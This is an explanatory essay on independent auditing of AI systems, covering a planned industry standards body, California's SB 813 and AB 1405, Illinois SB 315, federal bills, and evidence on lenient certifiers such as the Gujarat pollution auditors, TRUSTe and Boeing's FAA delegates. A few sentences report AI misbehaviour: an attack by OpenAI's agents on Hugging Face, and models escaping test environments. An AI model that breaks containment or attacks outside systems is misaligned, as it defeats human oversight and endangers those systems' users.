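Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called on September 12 for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies meant to set up the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

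The authority would set standards for outside testing of models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify independent auditors and spell out how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, already does some of this testing, but some members thought it had too few resources (Li).

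The group had also not settled who would have to take part. The authority would write the criteria for which models need assessment, and the founders did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round. They had discussed candidates for senior posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Beth Barnes, founder of the AI testing organisation METR, but had not yet approached everyone on the list.

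There was still no report of a launch in early December 2026. The White House had meanwhile obtained a looser promise, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. It calls for independent audits, internal controls on what models can do, and a board committee at each company to review progress. No one announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

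The commitment does include Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed a new regulator. Six companies have promised independent audits, but the promise means little until somebody decides what an auditor must examine and who is independent enough to do it. The authority might make those decisions.

### Is a body run by the laboratories better than nothing?

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026) that a self-regulatory organisation could do a narrow job as part of a larger system but must not replace public oversight. He fears rules that lock in the advantages of a few leading companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank, published the paper the day before news of the planned authority broke.

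Rivals have the same fear. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has a commercial interest in the accusation because Cohere competes with all three companies. But a body whose founders decide which models count as "frontier" and what tests those models must pass could easily put a small competitor at a disadvantage. It could also be too lenient, by choosing tests that the founders' own models already pass.

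The first argument for the authority is speed, since Congress is deadlocked on AI, the executive order stalled, and companies will release new models in the meantime. Large-scale tests need expensive computing and experts, most of whom work in the industry, so Hassabis argued that most of the money would have to come from industry. A shared standard might also help a company that wants to test for longer, because its rivals would be under pressure to do the same.

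Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, defend the plan with more reservations. They wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in July, when the plan still put the new body under the SEC, and thought that version could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem. Like Zeltser on AIUC-1, they compare a company that funds its own evaluator to one that pays for its own credit rating. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not fund whoever defines "safe" and "tested".

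They also want outsiders to have guaranteed access to models. Developers currently decide for each release whether to grant access, and usually require a non-disclosure agreement. FINRA can require access because a broker that shuts out its examiners cannot lawfully keep trading with the public, whereas an authority without statutory power could only request it.

The laboratories' version would therefore be funded like FINRA but without the supervision that makes FINRA more than a trade association. Stan notes that the proposed body's enforcement powers remain unspecified. The same companies and Microsoft had already founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on AI safety and standards. One person who had worked with the forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to public worry (Li).

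Even so, the authority could do some good if other institutions used its work, as insurers, shops and cities did with UL's. An insurer or a state legislature could insist on an auditor the authority had certified. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a similar route, in which a public body helps companies develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute says it does not want to impose requirements itself.

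For everyday advice, the authority's scope may matter more than its independence. The plans that led to it concentrate on cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception by AI systems. These dangers are serious, but a model could pass every test for them and still mishandle a question about chest pain or a pension. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. They had jobs, privacy and inequality in mind, but the same concern applies to bad medical advice.

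## How do new US laws place private verifiers under public authority?

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would let the leading developers decide who may audit them. Several American legislatures prefer to have private experts still do the testing but a public body decide who is fit to do it. Much of the thinking behind these laws comes from a proposal called *regulatory markets*.

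### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the proposal in 2019. Government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum crash rate for self-driving cars, and would license private companies to act as regulators. Each private regulator would design its own rules, tests and monitoring to achieve those results. Every company covered by the law would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one.

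For medical advice, a legislature might limit how many emergencies an assistant may miss and how many healthy people it may send to hospital. One licensed regulator might test assistants with actors playing patients, while another might read samples of real conversations. The government would judge the regulators by results, without needing to know in advance which method was better, and take away the licence of any regulator whose clients kept missing the targets.

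Hadfield and Clark argued that legislatures and agencies lack the expertise to write good technical rules for AI, while an industry that regulates itself does not answer to voters. Competition among private regulators would give them a reason to invent better and cheaper tests. But it could also tempt them to win clients by being lenient, so the government has to check results for itself.

That check is much easier for cars than for advice. Police record crashes, so the government would probably discover a lax regulator of self-driving cars within a few years. Nobody counts the heart attacks that follow bad answers from an assistant, so the government will struggle to tell whether a regulator of advice is inventive or just lenient.

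### California's SB 813

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, uses part of this design. It lets the state designate private assessors as independent verification organisations, or IVOs (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Companies, partnerships, universities, non-profits and individuals can qualify. Applicants must show their qualifications and tell the state's Government Operations Agency which benchmarks and methods they propose to use.

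The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff and manages its conflicts of interest. The applicant must also reach its conclusions free from control by the company it assesses, and must not depend on that company for its operations or management.

SB 813 keeps the client-pays model, since a developer may still pay its verifier at "reasonable market rates". Neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but a verifier may still hope that a good report will bring repeat business.

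A verifier may need computing credits and model access from a developer, as well as money. When the testing organisation METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR could hardly have done the work without access to a model like OpenAI's. A verifier in that position arguably depends on the developer for its operations, and the California agency will have to decide how much of this help to allow.

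The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier. It must take into account:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- false statements in applications or reports
- conflicts of interest
- poor records
- lapses in cybersecurity
- conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's integrity or competence

The list does not include bad results from products a verifier has approved. The agency could treat a series of bad results as a sign of incompetence, but the law does not require it to look for them. Hadfield and Clark's market relies on checking for such results.

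Each verifier must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than twelve months after its designation. The report summarises the verifier's standards and methods and discloses changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence. The verifier may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why. It does not have to report how many systems it assessed or how many failed, so Californians may never see a figure like UL's early pass rate.

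The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its deadline of January 1, 2028 is for the application rules, the criteria and the removal procedures, so the first designation could come later. The Next Web mistakenly reported this as the deadline for the state to certify verifiers.

SB 813 lets developers release and operate AI systems in California without using a verifier, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. A developer might still hire a verifier to satisfy an insurer or a large customer, or because a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence. UL's mark spread in a similar way, but fire insurers backed UL from the start.

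The agency must also post a prominent notice that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system, but few users will read it. If an assistant carried a badge from a "California-designated verifier", the man with chest pain would reasonably assume that California was involved in checking it.

### What the bill lost over the summer

The version that reached an Assembly hearing on July 1 was more ambitious and would have created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The governor would have appointed five members: people from a larger and a smaller AI business, an academic, and representatives of civil society and of workers. The attorney general and the president of the state's accountancy board would have filled the other two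 seats.

The commission was to publish two levels of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would have set out what an AI system had to do to obey California law, and an "advanced safety standard" would have covered products that went well beyond that. Ordinary auditors could have checked systems against the first. The IVOs, which the committee called "effectively super-auditors", would have specialised in the second.

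For everyday advice, the advanced standard was the most interesting part of the bill. The test would have been whether a product's risk was appropriate given its intended purpose, its "foreseeable uses and misuses", the people it affects, and how severe and likely the harms are. Even if OpenAI doesn't call ChatGPT a medical product, it can hardly claim that medical questions are unforeseeable. Such a standard could therefore have covered the chest-pain reply without anyone having to decide whether the assistant is a medical device.

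The signed law does not include the commission or the two levels. The Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's technology department, replaced a new agency for business regulation and consumer protection. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. It must also consider existing standards but does not have to write its own safety standard.

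In one respect, these cuts brought SB 813 closer to a regulatory market, because verifiers now propose their own tests instead of applying a commission's. But Hadfield and Clark wanted private regulators to compete on how to reach a target set by the government. In California, one verifier could propose a much easier test of medical advice than another, and the state has set no target against which to compare the two tests.

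### A register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version, which would have required auditors to enrol with the Government Operations Agency and meet minimum standards whenever a state law called for an audit.

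The registry is for auditors who check whether a company's AI complies with state law, while designation under SB 813 recognises expertise in assessing risk. The two overlap awkwardly. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law, but a later clause lets an IVO register without doing such audits. The agency will presumably clarify this in its rules.

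A registry is useful mainly when a law requires audits. According to the Assembly committee's history, earlier versions of several California bills required independent audits, including SB 53 on the most powerful models, SB 243 on companion chatbots and SB 503 on bias in health-care AI, but none of those requirements had become law by July 2026. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of any framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. If that is right, AB 1405 gives legislators less reason to leave audits out of future bills.

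### Illinois, chatbots for children, and Congress

Illinois made audits compulsory in SB 315, which applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor can see all the material reasonably needed for the audit. The audit report must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important departures, and assess its internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must also name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency can get the full report, and the developer publishes a summary on its website.

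These are good rules for finding out whether a company did what it promised. If a developer's plan calls for tests of whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, an auditor can ask for the test records and the name of the person who approved the release. But the company writes the plan, and a plan for catastrophic risks doesn't have to cover advice about symptoms such as chest pain. Illinois also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for AI. Illinois requires audits, which California does not, but it could make good use of California's list of auditors.

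In the version before the legislature in July 2026, SB 1119, a California bill on chatbots and children, would have required operators of companion chatbots to undergo an independent audit every year. The attorney general would have written the professional standards for the auditors and could have passed some of their findings to other agencies and public prosecutors. The auditors would have had to examine how a chatbot talks to a lonely or distressed teenager, which is closer to checking advice than anything in the Illinois law. SB 1119 could be more specific than SB 813 because it dealt with one type of product and one group of users.

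Other states have been more tentative. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification, with a report due on November 1, 2026. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained in a letter about a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5 and a proposal in Ohio, HB 628, because it feared that developers would face conflicting sets of "best practices". That concern is fair if developers have to pass each state's tests, but much weaker while the schemes are voluntary.

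Congress has wavered on whether a federal law should replace the state ones. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. A federal centre for AI standards would have licensed IVOs, and each large developer would have had to hire one twice a year. The centre could have disciplined verifiers and referred developers to the attorney general. The draft probably came closer to a regulatory market than any other American proposal, because companies would have had to buy verification and the government could have revoked a verifier's licence. It would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

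On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It focused on catastrophic risk and placed heavier duties, including independent audits, on larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) noted that the bill's sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

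Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte does not formally back the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rivals. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on IVOs for testing. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies.

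FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three bills and has no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues prefer SAFE, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. That seems long, but a new regulator would need some of that time to hire qualified evaluators. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December.

| Law or bill | Must anyone use a verifier or auditor? | What would they check? | Does it reach ordinary advice? |
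| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 (signed) | No | The risks of an AI system, by methods the verifier proposes | It can, if somebody pays for such a check |
| California AB 1405 (signed) | No; it registers auditors | Compliance with other state laws | Only where another law covers advice |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed) | Yes, large developers, yearly from 2028 | Compliance with the law and the developer's own safety plan | No, only catastrophic risk |
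| California SB 1119 (July 2026 draft) | Yes, operators of companion chatbots, yearly | Compliance with the bill's safety rules | Partly, in conversations with companion chatbots |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, larger developers of the most advanced models | The dangers of those models and how developers manage them | No, mainly catastrophic risk |

The measures that require someone to hire an auditor mostly do not cover ordinary advice. SB 813 could cover it, but participation is voluntary for developers.

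### From voluntary to compulsory

California's scheme may not stay voluntary for long. On November 18, Newsom's administration published a report recommending that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and use, and have the power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Her own proposal had included compulsory purchase from the beginning.

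Newsom leaves office soon, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put independent verification into law. On December 1, Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that McNerney had proposed mandatory safety evaluations. Newsom planned to issue an order the following week so that agencies could prepare for new laws before the legislature passed them. He had already told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405.

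The baseline standards could in principle cover advice, since they would apply to every AI company. But the report's urgency comes from the risks Newsom's office cited, which were dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and the danger of AI systems that design their own successors. Regulators are therefore unlikely to begin with health advice, such as an assistant's answers about reflux.

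The federal government is moving faster than California but has prepared less. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The September accord did not specify who counts as an independent auditor, so developers may choose their first auditors a year before California has to publish its criteria.

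Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the safeguards under review, or agree on a scope that left out the biggest risks. She wants auditors to disclose their business relationships before they start and to submit to outside quality checks. Her own firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from such rules, but the rules are still sensible, and a developer with a strict auditor should welcome them too.

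### The argument over verifiers

Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored SB 813, which in California means it promoted the bill and helped to shape it. Supporters of its approach say that technical rules written into a statute can be out of date before they take effect, whereas independent experts can keep revising their tests. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, added in its letter to the Assembly committee that a higher standard would give careful developers a credible way to show they had done more than the minimum.

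The first argument is strong. A legislature that had fixed a list of medical test questions in 2024 would now be testing assistants on questions their developers had probably used in training. But even if the methods can change, the aim of the tests has to stay fixed, or a verifier can revise its tests until its clients pass them. The alliance's argument about careful developers also depended on the advanced standard, which the legislature dropped. Under the signed law, a developer can show that a designated verifier examined its product, but a buyer has to read the report to learn whether the test was hard.

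The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the July bill unless the legislature amended it. It argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, transport, education and every other field that uses AI. Established standards bodies draw on thousands of specialists over many years. The Chamber also objected that the commission might in effect make rules without the public notice, evidence and court review that California normally requires of its agencies.

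Both objections apply especially to general-purpose assistants, which give advice in all those fields and change every few months, too quickly for a process that takes many years. However, a commission could have used specialist panels, as the committee suggested, and removing the commission did not supply the missing expertise. The Government Operations Agency now has to judge whether a verifier's proposed medical or financial tests are good, with less public structure for doing so.

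The Chamber and other business groups had also argued, in a letter about AB 1405, that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and that auditors needed professional standards and real consequences for misconduct. That was a good reason to build a profession before relying on it, but a weaker one for waiting indefinitely, because few people will train as AI auditors while nobody has to hire them.

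In 2024 Anthropic took a similarly gradual view. It expected some outside testing to become compulsory, but wanted government, industry and academics to try out methods first because it was not clear what would work. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an aviation-style regulator, with compulsory testing by a qualified third party for models above a certain size. The Assembly committee quotes both positions.

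Anthropic's best argument is its comparison with aircraft. A crash kills people who had no say in how carefully the manufacturer tested the plane, so manufacturers don't get to decide how much testing to do. A model that helped someone release a pathogen could likewise kill people who never used it, and a company that had declined a voluntary check could not undo the harm. Anthropic's plan is also stricter than SB 813 about evaluators' independence. Evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and could publish their disagreements with it. They could be paid from public money or a pooled fund, so that they did not depend on any one developer.

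But Amodei's tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could worsen the other dangers. They would not cover everyday advice. Aircraft are also easier to certify in some ways, because a plane has a known job and investigators usually find out when and why one crashed. An agency that certified an assistant's advice would have neither advantage.

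*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), warns that assessors still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure, and that nobody can easily predict how people will use an AI system. The paper also warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies from smaller rivals, as Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) recounts. Industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk, so they may miss harms to civil rights. In CDT's view, a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

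Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI governance work, argues that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour unless somebody can act on what they find. The PIP scandal supports her argument, since ending the fraud took a regulator with the power to stop sales.

One answer to CDT is that an imperfect check on the worst dangers is better than none, and that governments can cover everyday harms later. This is a persuasive argument for starting with the worst dangers, but a less persuasive one that governments will ever get to the everyday harms. Bogen herself welcomed California's laws as a first step toward a system with more required audits. She told CIO Dive that they seemed "only beneficial" as a source of information for businesses.

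Unlike the compulsory schemes, SB 813 also leaves open the possibility that someone other than a developer could hire a verifier, because it does not limit hiring to developers. A hospital group, an insurer or a consumer organisation could pay a verifier to ask several assistants thousands of questions about chest pain and publish the results. Much of this testing requires only the publicly available product, so a developer would have little power to narrow its scope.

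## Do private certifiers or public agencies go easier on those they oversee?

Under the client-pays model, a certifier could lose a good deal by failing a product, whereas a hospital group that hired a verifier to test several assistants would lose nothing if one of them failed. Government officials can also gain from pleasing an industry, so agencies need the same scrutiny.

### The price of a refusal

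Suppose a certifier charges a client $50,000 a year, expects to keep it for five years, and then finds what looks like a serious fault in the client's product. If the certifier refuses the certificate, the client leaves and the certifier loses $250,000 in fees. If it passes the product, there is a 2% chance that the fault will cause a scandal costing the certifier $5 million in damages and lost business, an expected loss of $100,000. On these invented figures, the certifier is $150,000 better off passing the product.

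The table shows how some possible reforms would change a certifier's financial incentives. A certifier has a financial reason to be strict when refusing certification costs it less than granting it.

| Reform | What changes | Cost of refusing | Expected cost of passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| The client must change certifier after one more year | One year of fees is at stake instead of five | $50,000 | $100,000 |
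| An outside body assigns the certifier and pays it from a common fund | The client cannot take the fees away | $0 | $100,000 |
| An inspector rechecks one product in five and fines the certifier $1 million for passing a bad one | The certifier also faces a 20% chance of a fine | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| The law makes a scandal three times as expensive | $5 million becomes $15 million | $250,000 | $300,000 |

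Fees are not all profit, however. A certifier that keeps less than 40 cents of each dollar would lose less than $100,000 by refusing certification, so it would have reason to be strict even without reform. Heavier liability works only if the certifier has enough money or insurance, since a small firm with $1 million in assets cannot pay $15 million in damages. California's rule that a verifier's fee may not depend on the result does not change this calculation, because the certifier is worried about losing next year's contract.

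Few engineers would do this calculation. They are more likely to give a familiar client the benefit of the doubt, which can have the same result without anyone deciding to cheat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tried several of these reforms together. Plants that could pollute heavily must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution board. The rules already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

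For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new audit rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

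Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from using better firms. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

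This is unusually good evidence that how a checker is hired and paid affects what it reports. But the researchers introduced the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms reinforce each other, because a plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor, and auditors who faced only rechecks would still compete for clients who want leniency.

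The pollution board also penalised offenders, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity at least once to about one in ten of the plants. A plant therefore had good reason to clean up when its auditor became more honest. The developer of an AI assistant might have no such reason to improve if nobody could penalise it for a bad report.

A much larger study of factory inspections had a similar result, though it was not an experiment. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed 16,795 audits that one big auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for problems such as child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. They recorded fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand buying the goods did.

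Brands nearly always decided who would pay, so bad factories could not easily arrange to pay for their own audits. The statistical model also compared audits of the same factory, which removes lasting differences between factories. But no second team rechecked the factories, as the engineers did in Gujarat, so some of the difference could reflect real changes in the factories.

Short and colleagues also found that auditors recorded fewer violations when someone on the team had inspected the same factory before. This finding supports requiring clients to change auditors. But teams with less experience and training also found fewer violations, so replacing a veteran with a beginner could make an audit worse.

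### Rival rating agencies

A certifier's reputation should make it careful, since buyers will stop trusting a mark that is often wrong. Reputation has less effect if rivals are about to take the certifier's business anyway. In the invented example, competition makes a disappointed client more likely to leave and reduces the future profits that a scandal would put at risk.

Credit ratings, which the rated companies pay for, offer a way to test this. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the American market. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so researchers could compare them.

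Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings as Fitch's share of an industry grew. The two agencies' ratings also became a poorer guide to bond yields and defaults. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated sound, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

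Fitch did not enter industries at random, however, and might have grown fastest where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn tested several explanations of this kind and rejected them. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used a different method to account for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

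*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found mixed results too, for government debt from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller rival, gained share. It also found that regulatory pressure weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

Competition between certifiers may therefore lower quality, but the evidence does not show that it always will. There is even less evidence that competition will make certifiers strict, which would happen only if clients wanted strictness.

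### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

A lax certifier can do harm even if it treats every client alike, because the companies with the most to hide may be the most eager for its seal. The best-known case is TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's member list with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites by downloading their programs to check for spyware and entering a new email address in each form to see how much junk mail arrived.

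In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman reports that among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, more than twice the rate among sites without it.

Edelman sets out the condition that a seal must meet to be useful:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

A privacy seal gives users useful information only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this test. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements and gave users a little useful information, so privacy seals were not bound to fail.

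TRUSTe seldom acted on complaints. It had received 3,416 since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change its practices. Its members paid it fees, so it would have lost money by expelling them.

Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also tested for slightly different things than TRUSTe, whose rules allowed a site to send hundreds of emails a week. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor sometimes treated good sites as bad, that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in its programme, and that it had never certified a third, which was on its list by mistake. These objections may reduce the 5.4% figure, but they do little to address the main problem, which is that a user would probably expect a site with a "trust" seal not to install spyware.

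In 2014 the privacy-seal company TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the Federal Trade Commission's charge that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. However, the FTC had endorsed private privacy seals in 1999 as an alternative to regulation.

### Capture in public agencies

A drug company cannot take its application to a competitor of the FDA, so an agency like the FDA does not face the $250,000 loss in the example. Its officials have other reasons to be lenient. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that favours a few firms may be worth millions to each of them and cost each member of the public only a few dollars, so only the firms organise. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s, which tended to be lower where lorries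 competed more directly with railways.

Stigler's theory explains some regulation well, but it makes capture too easy to allege, because almost every decision helps some company. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2014 book on the subject, set a stricter test. A critic must say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended and helped to cause the change. In the late 1980s, for example, people with AIDS campaigned for quicker drug approvals. Drug companies gained from the changes that followed, but that alone would not prove that they had captured the FDA.

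An industry can influence officials who hope to work in it later. In a 2018 paper, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported that American patent examiners who left for private firms handling patent applications had granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. The examiners had also been generous to other firms where they might have hoped to work. Later inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker applications through, rather than simply joining firms whose applications were good.

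The prospect of a private-sector job does not always make officials lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the agency had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because a tough record showed their skill. But Jess Cornaggia and colleagues found in 2016 that credit analysts at private rating agencies tended to inflate the ratings of companies that were about to hire them.

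Agencies can also have a financial interest in their decisions. The US patent office collects renewal fees only on patents it has granted. After it came to depend almost entirely on fees in the early 1990s, it became more likely to grant the kinds of patent that earned it the most, according to a 2013 study by Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman. UL Solutions has a similar interest in approving products, because it collects follow-up fees from those that pass.

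Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their drugs, whether or not it approves them. In return, the agency agreed to deadlines for its decisions. It negotiates the terms with the industry every five years before Congress renews the programme, so companies have some influence over how the agency works, even though none of them can buy an approval.

Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but a larger study by Carpenter and others in 2012 found a similar pattern. The likely cause is haste, since officials facing a deadline may approve a doubtful drug instead of asking more questions.

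Quicker decisions helped patients too. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the fee programme had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about the benefits of new drugs. Still, they make it hard to meet Carpenter and Moss's test, which would require showing that the fees turned the FDA against the public interest.

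The evidence is worse for private checkers chosen and paid by the client than for public agencies. The auditors in Gujarat invented readings on a large scale, and the studies of agencies found nothing as blatant. But these studies cover different industries and countries, so they cannot show that an agency would have been stricter with the same product. Agencies can also be too cautious, because the public notices a bad approval more readily than the harm from a delay.

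### Boeing's inspectors

Aircraft certification in the United States combines public and private oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep an aircraft from flying, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed these employees itself. They represented the FAA, but Boeing paid them and could influence their careers.

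The FAA left Boeing to do much of the safety assessment of MCAS, new flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply, and it relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made MCAS more powerful but did not fully explain the change to the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn. False sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

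Boeing had money at stake in the FAA's decision because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. A 2020 congressional investigation also drew attention to a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

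Both the private checker and the FAA, which had trusted it, had failings. The same investigation found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions.

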